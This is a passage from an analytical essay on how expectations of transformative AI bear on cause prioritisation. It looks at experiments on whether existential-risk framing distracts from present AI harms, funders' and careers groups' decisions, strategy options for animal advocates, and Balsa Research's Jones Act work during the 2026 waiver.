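As expected, the stories about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right, the same stories should also have lowered ratings of present harms.

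| Effect of the existential-risk stories on ratings of present harms | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

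Six of the seven effects are increases. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant. The one decrease, in how much impact people thought present harms would have, fell just short of significance. It is worth taking seriously, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Based on that experiment's figures, any real fall in perceived impact was unlikely to be more than about 0.2 points out of ten.

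In the third experiment, all four groups thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. That claim is more cautious than the article's title and fits the mixed results better.

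The experiments are much less informative for someone campaigning for hens than for someone who works on biased algorithms. People may treat all the dangers of AI as one subject, so a frightening story about one could make the others seem more believable. Hens have no such connection with AI. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants how important they thought other issues in society were, which is closer to the campaigner's question, but their article does not report the answers.

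Five headlines are also far less exposure than years of news, and the ratings didn't make participants choose between the two kinds of harm. Someone can rate both nine out of ten, but a senator with one free afternoon can attend only one of two hearings. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the result counts against a simple version of the distraction argument about individuals. It leaves open the effect on funding, expertise, regulators and political agendas, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

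Government actions give the critics some reassurance. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. The European Union's 2026 amendment banned nudification apps, which are harming people now. Narayanan used to make the distraction argument but has publicly said he was wrong. He thinks campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts, although they have mostly been unwilling to work together.

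Attention to one AI issue can benefit another because one law often serves both. For example, a legislature can vote once to require independent audits of AI companies that check for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. A ban on cages for farm animals needs its own vote, so it could lose legislative time to AI even if AI issues never took time from each other.

### AI as an opening for older reforms

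Some older reforms may gain from the attention AI receives. In Kingdon's terms, AI provides a widely discussed problem, and advocates of an older reform may already have a solution. One example is checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which American policy now emphasises more. Another is the EU's ban on nudification apps, which went into a bill on AI even though sexual images made or shared without consent were a problem before the apps existed.

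Income support could be another. Proposals for a guaranteed income long predate today's AI, and large job losses would give politicians a reason to reconsider them. Jones and Baumgartner found that Congress responded to public worry about the economy more than to unemployment itself, which suggests that the opportunity for reform might come before many people had lost their jobs. If people stayed calm, a real rise in unemployment might not be enough to create that opportunity. Advocates would also need a proposal that a government could pay for and administer within months. Otherwise legislators might choose something smaller, such as a temporary extension of unemployment benefits, and consider the problem dealt with.

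Faster permits for power plants and transmission lines are a less straightforward case. Data centres need a lot of electricity, so AI companies have a motive to support a reform that wind and solar developers also want. Their support could bring in politicians who had no interest in helping wind farms. But the companies might settle for a law that speeds up permits only for power plants that serve data centres, and would then have little reason to keep campaigning for broader reform. People who don't want a data centre nearby would also have a new reason to oppose faster permits.

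Reforms that AI has pushed aside are harder to identify than those it has helped, because a bill that never gets a hearing may leave almost no record, and most bills fail anyway. A researcher could look at bills that already had a hearing or vote scheduled when an AI emergency occurred, and compare their progress with that of similar bills in quieter years. Hearing records like those Jones and Baumgartner collected would make such a study possible.

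Spisak and colleagues recommend that climate campaigners present climate change, pandemics and other crises as parts of one connected problem, so they no longer compete for attention. Their data show why campaigners might want to do this, but not whether it works. The connection also has to be believable. Legislators can easily see why job losses from AI might call for income support, but a campaigner who described battery cages as an AI problem would probably lose their trust.

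The campaigner might do better to seek a modest addition to a bill that is going to pass anyway. If a legislature were already writing rules for AI on farms, for example, she could ask it to require farms that monitor their hens with AI to share the footage with welfare inspectors. This requirement would not need its own place on the agenda, and it would make a later cage ban easier to enforce. She would still have to win the vote on the ban, because the requirement would not get any hens out of their cages.

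## What funders and campaigners have decided

Real funders and campaigners face the same choice as the imaginary hen campaigner. Some have explained what they decided and how much AI influenced the decision.

### Faster spending on global health

In December 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to the programmes that GiveWell would recommend in 2026. In July 2026 it raised this to $1 billion, together with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The new sum nearly doubles the total committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade, and Coefficient Giving calls the increase a one-off.

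It also lowered its funding bar, the minimum good per dollar it expects from a grant in global health and wellbeing, from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. 1x is the good done by giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A health programme meets the new bar if it saves a year of healthy life for $100 or less. The old limit was $50, so a programme that saves a healthy year for $80 would have failed before and passes now.

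The new bar is still demanding. If a dollar's value is inversely proportional to the recipient's income, a dollar given to someone who lives on $500 a year counts as 100x. A programme at the new bar does ten times as much good as giving them the cash.

Coefficient Giving's main reason for spending faster is that it expects Good Ventures and others to give much more money to this kind of work in future. Once those donors have funded the cheapest ways of saving lives, each dollar will achieve less than it does today. Charities also need time to hire staff and move into new regions before they can use much larger sums. AI is a secondary reason, and the third is that Good Ventures has long preferred to spend faster.

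The argument about AI concerns when to spend money already set aside for health. Coefficient Giving expects that transformative AI, if handled safely, could make the world far richer and reduce the need for global health donations. Suppose unspent money grows by 7% a year, and nobody needs it once transformative AI arrives. If the median arrival date is 20 years away, each year of waiting raises the money's expected value by about 3%. At ten years, the growth and the risk that AI makes the money unnecessary almost exactly cancel out. At five years, each year of waiting lowers the expected value by about 7%. A funder whose timeline shortens from 20 years to five should therefore switch from saving to spending.

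None of this shows how much money should go to health and how much to AI. Coefficient Giving is expanding its AI work quickly for the same reason, since money meant to influence the arrival of transformative AI is of little use afterwards. It can expand its health and AI work at the same time because its total spending is growing.

The announcement doesn't quantify AI's role in the decision. Two of Coefficient Giving's leaders, Alexander Berger and Otis Reid, have different AI timelines, and the announcement calls the implications for health work "more nuanced". AI may also have influenced the decision in a way unrelated to timelines. The future donations depend on the value of some very volatile assets, which Coefficient Giving does not name. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz expected a lot of new money for charity as employees of OpenAI and Anthropic became able to sell their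 shares. If Coefficient Giving is counting on donors like these, the AI boom also contributed to its main reason for the decision.

Coefficient Giving's reasons for choosing GiveWell had little to do with AI. It estimates that 1,000x on its own scale is about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, while GiveWell had been turning down anything below six times. A programme at five times the benchmark therefore met Coefficient Giving's standard but not GiveWell's, and extra money should narrow that gap. Programmes that deliver health care directly are also easier to expand than research or advocacy.

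The choice happens to suit short timelines. Two recent grants, for example, fund programmes that don't need decades to do most of their good. One pays for teams to vaccinate children in parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo where few have had routine vaccines. The other provides infants in Burkina Faso with an antibiotic that cut child deaths by about 14% in a large trial.

The lower bar could still let in some slow programmes. In the 2022 critique of GiveWell's discount rate, deworming lost about 45% of its value once the calculation allowed for AI. A programme that started at 2,000x would still qualify after a similar loss, with a score of 1,100x. A donor who looked only at what Coefficient Giving funds next year could easily conclude that it had ignored AI.

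### A careers group chooses AI

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus its new work on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It thought AI companies might build AGI by 2030 and that too few people were working on the risks, so it concluded that most of the best careers were now in this area. It kept its existing articles and podcasts on other problems online.

Some readers worried that people interested in animals or global health would lose one of the best-known sources of careers advice. Others thought that newcomers unconvinced by the case for focusing on AI might drift away from effective altruism.

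These criticisms matter more for an advice group than for one campaigner, because the group's choice affects where many other people work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group used to help 50 people a year into AI work and 50 into other causes. After the change it helps 80 into AI and none into other causes, because some people who wanted to help animals won't switch. It has gained 30 AI workers and lost 50 others, so the change does more good only if the average AI worker achieves more than about 1.7 times as much as the average worker in the other causes. Someone who accepts 80,000 Hours' view of the risks will think the difference is easily that large, but the required ratio is higher than it would be if everyone followed the advice.

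### The advice to animal advocates

An animal advocate who expects transformative AI soon can carry on as before, look for quicker results, try to influence what AI does to animals, or work on AI safety in general.

Hardly anyone in this debate defends carrying on unchanged. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* calls it "quite clearly the wrong answer". The post makes exceptions for people who have considered the evidence and doubt that transformative AI will come soon, and for those unusually well placed to do good if it comes late. According to the post, probably few advocates who accept short timelines fall into the second group, because advocates who both understand the argument and are willing to act on it are rare, and so already unusually useful.

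After about two days of work on the question, Vaintrob and West tentatively concluded that the field did not yet need radical changes. *On the desperate search for high-stakes action-guidance in TAIxAnimals*, written in 2026 by someone who works on AI and animals, also proposes small changes. ("TAI" is transformative AI.) Advocates could move some of their donations to faster projects and practise skills that AI is not yet replacing, such as talking to people in person. They could also set *tripwires*, events that they agree in advance will make them change their plans. The post suggests watching mainly for signs that AI is slowing down, because signs that transformative AI is less than a year away would leave little time to do anything useful. The hen campaigner might decide, for example, that two years without much progress in AI would justify starting a slow campaign she had put off.

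*Animal advocates should respond* suggests that advocates who want quick results work cooperatively with producers and retailers who can change their practices at once. But it cautions that moving all advocates to quick improvements could make abolition less likely by the time AI arrives. Its reasoning is that if AI's arrival settles how people treat animals for a very long time, whether factory farming still exists then may matter more than whether animals suffered less in the years just before.

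This reservation matters only if abolition is achievable in time. With seven years left, it almost certainly isn't, so the quick improvements look better than a campaign that is a fifth of the way to its goal.

Some advocates are trying to influence how AI affects animals. One proposed replacing the goal of ending factory farming by 2100 with that of ensuring by 2030 that advanced AI and the people who control it act in animals' interests. Compassion in Machine Learning writes synthetic training data intended to make AI models more sympathetic to animals, and Sentient Futures promotes tests of how models treat animals. *Animal advocates should respond* supports such work but warns that clumsy attempts could alienate the AI researchers whose help advocates need, or cause a public backlash against AI that seems to favor animals too much.

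Vaintrob and West accept parts of this approach and reject others.

| Vaintrob and West recommend | They advise against |
|---|---|
| Watching for decisions that could lock in bad treatment of animals | Narrow projects that pay off only if AI is transformative, such as trying to fix one set of values in place |
| More exploratory research on what AI means for animals | Building a mass movement around AI and animals |
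| Skills, staff and money that can move to whatever animals turn out to need | Campaigns against the use of AI to run farms |
| Using AI in ordinary campaigns, and raising money from people who have invested in AI | Concentrating on farmed animals when planning for the distant future |

They also recommend heavily discounting slow projects, as they did in the calculation that cut the useful life of Polish companies' promises from 37 years to nine. Their advice about farmed animals follows from their expectation that some new technology will replace farm animals, as tractors replaced oxen. They think that if animals survive in large numbers, it will probably be because people are attached to nature, so most of them will be wild.

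Vaintrob and West would fund work aimed at the world after AI only if it was *robust*, meaning there was a specific reason to expect good results in many different futures. *On the desperate search* considers such robustness impossible because the futures differ too much. It warns that advocates who promise robustness will feel pressure to invent a story whenever their project looks harmful in some future. It recommends that they choose a few futures in which they can see what to do, such as one of great abundance, and state their assumptions openly.

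The two positions differ less than they seem to, since both require an advocate to explain how a project would help. They disagree about projects that would do great good in one plausible future and some harm in another. Vaintrob and West would probably reject such a project, whereas under the newer post's approach an advocate could go ahead after weighing it against the alternatives.

The same post argues that making AI care about animals in general may do them little good. People who care more about animals often switch to eating smaller ones, and so eat a greater number. An AI agent that refuses to book bullfight tickets might save no animals. One reader replied that bullfights affect people's attitudes, and that ending them would free the campaigners who now work against them. Testing whether an AI will book bullfight tickets may be a reasonable start, but the test's designers still have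 to show that a better score means less suffering.

Finally, advocates can work on AI safety in general. *Animal advocates should respond* was written by someone who has done roughly that, moving into AI safety and governance, the welfare of AI systems, and building the effective altruism movement. The reason is that AI could kill every animal, spread life to other planets or create huge numbers of sentient machines, and any of these would matter more than today's farms.

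Safe AI could still serve people who want cheap eggs, so hen campaigners may want something in return for supporting it. *On the desperate search* suggests a trade in which animal advocates support AI safety, and people in AI safety, who have some influence over how companies build AI, use part of it to help animals. Such a trade depends on trust because neither side can force the other to deliver. The post therefore urges advocates to write down rules for their own conduct and follow them.

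### Changes at animal organisations

Individuals seem to have changed their plans in response to AI more than organisations have. *The Tsunami is Coming* compares animal advocates to children building a sandcastle with their backs to the wave, and most established charities still seem to be following their existing plans. For *The impacts of AI on animal advocacy*, Animal Charity Evaluators asked five charities that it recommends or funds how they use AI. However, a charity may use AI to write its leaflets without changing its plans.

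Sentient Futures, formerly AI for Animals, is the clearest case of a change in purpose, though it already worked on AI. Its founder, Constance Li, writes in an Effective Altruism Forum profile of coming to care about all kinds of nonhumans, including artificial minds. Work in the wider field has also become more concrete. *On the desperate search* recalls complaints in 2025 that the field was producing a lot of talk and few results, but finds this less worrying now that people have built several tests and training methods.

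Public examples of an established animal charity dropping a slow campaign because of AI are hard to find. This could be denial, as some critics think, but there are also better reasons for it. Vaintrob and West found several promising ideas that were ready for a researcher to examine, but hardly any that a charity could start on immediately, so a director who accepted the argument for switching might still not have a good enough project to switch to. A charity also has staff, donors and allies who signed up for a particular campaign.

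### Why Balsa Research works on shipping

Zvi Mowshowitz writes mainly about AI and expects it to arrive soon, but he also founded an organisation to work on the Jones Act, a shipping law from 1920. The Act requires any ship carrying goods between two American ports to be American-built, American-owned, American-flagged and mostly American-crewed. Such ships are very expensive. The number of ocean-going ships that meet these conditions has fallen from more than 400 in 1950 to 93, according to Americans for Prosperity's *The Jones Act Fails America* (2026).

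Mowshowitz's organisation, Balsa Research, does slow preparatory work for reform, partly because the work is important, cheap and neglected. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz describes the chance of a huge win as "real if unlikely". The other reason is that people who have no hope for the future will not fight to protect it, and Mowshowitz thinks AI will require them to. In *Balsa Update and General Thank You*, Mowshowitz (2023) made a similar point about institutions, arguing that sensible reforms would build a world better able to handle AI and more confident that it can do sensible things.

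The argument from hope is hard to assess. Nobody has measured whether winning one reform makes people more willing to work on another danger, and few voters would notice the repeal of a shipping law. The case therefore depends mostly on the first reason.

Balsa stays out of AI policy because other groups already work on it. Mowshowitz argued in 2023 that it was much better to fund and guide those groups than to start another one. Balsa Research's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) repeats this argument and states that the organisation cares deeply about AI policy. Balsa therefore accepts that AI matters more than shipping, but holds that one more AI policy group would not do more good than a shipping group with almost no rivals.

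The project also diverts very little time or money from AI work. Balsa Research's *Keeping Up Against the Joneses* (2025) reports spending of about $143,000 in 2025, including $45,000 in research grants. Mowshowitz, its founder, advises it part-time without pay and still writes about AI. Closing Balsa would free a few hours of his week, and perhaps some of that money, for AI safety.

Mowshowitz's *Repeal the Jones Act of 1920* cites an estimate by the economists Ryan Kellogg and Richard Sweeney that, without the Act, consumers of petroleum products would gain $769 million a year and producers would lose $367 million, a net gain of about $400 million. Balsa would need to raise the chance of repeal by only about 0.04 percentage points for the expected gains to cover its spending. This rough calculation assumes that Balsa spends $143,000 a year for ten years, and that repeal then brings ten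 years of those gains before AI makes them irrelevant.

Coefficient Giving's bar of 1,000x is much harder to reach. If the gains go to people who earn about $50,000, Balsa has to raise the chance of repeal by about 36 percentage points. If AI leaves only two years of gains, even guaranteeing repeal would fall short. The real gains could be several times larger, because this estimate covers only petroleum. Balsa does not consider itself an effective altruist project, so its founder need not accept the comparison. But a donor who does accept it and expects transformative AI soon would probably do more good by funding vaccines.

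Balsa's research for its slow campaign to reform the Jones Act has already helped it respond to a faster-moving proposal. In February 2025 the US Trade Representative proposed that American-built ships carry 20% of the country's exports. Jennifer Chen, who runs Balsa day to day, writes in *Springtime in DC for Balsa* that the existing ships could carry about 2%. Nearly everyone was objecting to another part of the plan, which would have charged some ships millions of dollars to enter American ports. Chen testified about the export rule within about a month of hearing of it. The government soon dropped nearly all of the rule, and Chen gives Balsa 1–3% of the credit. Responding to the proposal also delayed Balsa's work on the Jones Act.

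### The 2026 waiver

Balsa Research does not lobby. In *Current Thinking Around the Jones Act*, it predicts that market forces and outside pressure will eventually break the Act, and says it plans to have research and a draft law ready when a policy window opens.

A war created an opening of sorts in 2026. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas, effectively closed. On 17 March the US government suspended the Jones Act for hundreds of energy and farm products (Lewis, 2026, *The Jones Act Waiver of 2026*). The waiver was initially for 60 days, but after three extensions it now runs until 14 February 2027, making it the longest in the law's history.

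Trade changed quickly. In April, ships carried 190,000 barrels of petroleum a day from the Gulf Coast to the West Coast, up from less than 30,000 in January and February (Troderman, 2026, *Waterborne shipments from the U.S. Gulf Coast increased in April and May*). Puerto Rico had been buying propane from countries as far away as Nigeria because no qualifying ship could bring it from the mainland. It then imported more from the Gulf Coast in 160 days than in the previous 20 years.

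The savings were modest. American Action Forum's *The Jones Act Petroleum Waiver* (2026) estimates them at $100–110 million between March and November, with minimal effect on petrol prices. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that shipments continued at the same pace after the government tightened the rules in August. The same method gives savings of about $70 million for the cargo that foreign ships carried in the first 160 days.

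Critics and defenders of the Jones Act read the evidence differently. The Cato Institute economist Scott Lincicome argues that the American fleet was already fully booked, so foreign ships were meeting demand that the Act had suppressed (Lincicome, in *Defenders of the Jones Act have lost*). Argus Media found that qualifying vessels were probably near most of the voyages. Both could be true, since a nearby ship may already be booked. Balsa Research compared American ships' operations before and during the waiver and found no effect from the foreign voyages. An industry-commissioned report covered by gCaptain argues that the waiver does nothing for consumers and gives American cargo to foreign fleets.

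The industry managed to narrow the waiver but not to end it. After shipbuilders and their allies in Congress objected, the White House added limits in August (Reuters, *White House Extends Jones Act Waiver in Longest Suspension in Law's History*, 2026). A company must now apply for each voyage, and officials check whether an American ship could make it. The Department of War makes the final decision (Schuler, *Jones Act Waiver Extended Another 90 Days*, 2026). The government had granted about 300 waivers under the earlier rules, but only about 48 under the new ones by mid-November (MarineLink, *White House to Extend Jones Act Shipping Waiver*, 2026).

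The Act is still in force. Lincicome points out that companies will not build new routes and businesses around an exemption that lasts a few months, so the waiver shows only part of what repeal might do. It has still produced evidence that campaigners lacked. Americans for Prosperity also drew on Balsa's research for a brief against the Act in June. But the waiver began before Balsa had finished preparing. Its policy binder of evidence and proposals for legislators was still on its list of work for 2026. In April, three weeks into the waiver, Balsa had yet to write its draft law, which it planned to do once it was satisfied with the research.

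Balsa had chosen to work on the Jones Act less than three years earlier, and it could not have used an AI timeline to predict when a war would close the strait. A campaigner who is working on a slow reform and expects rapid AI progress might reasonably draft the law first and improve the research later.
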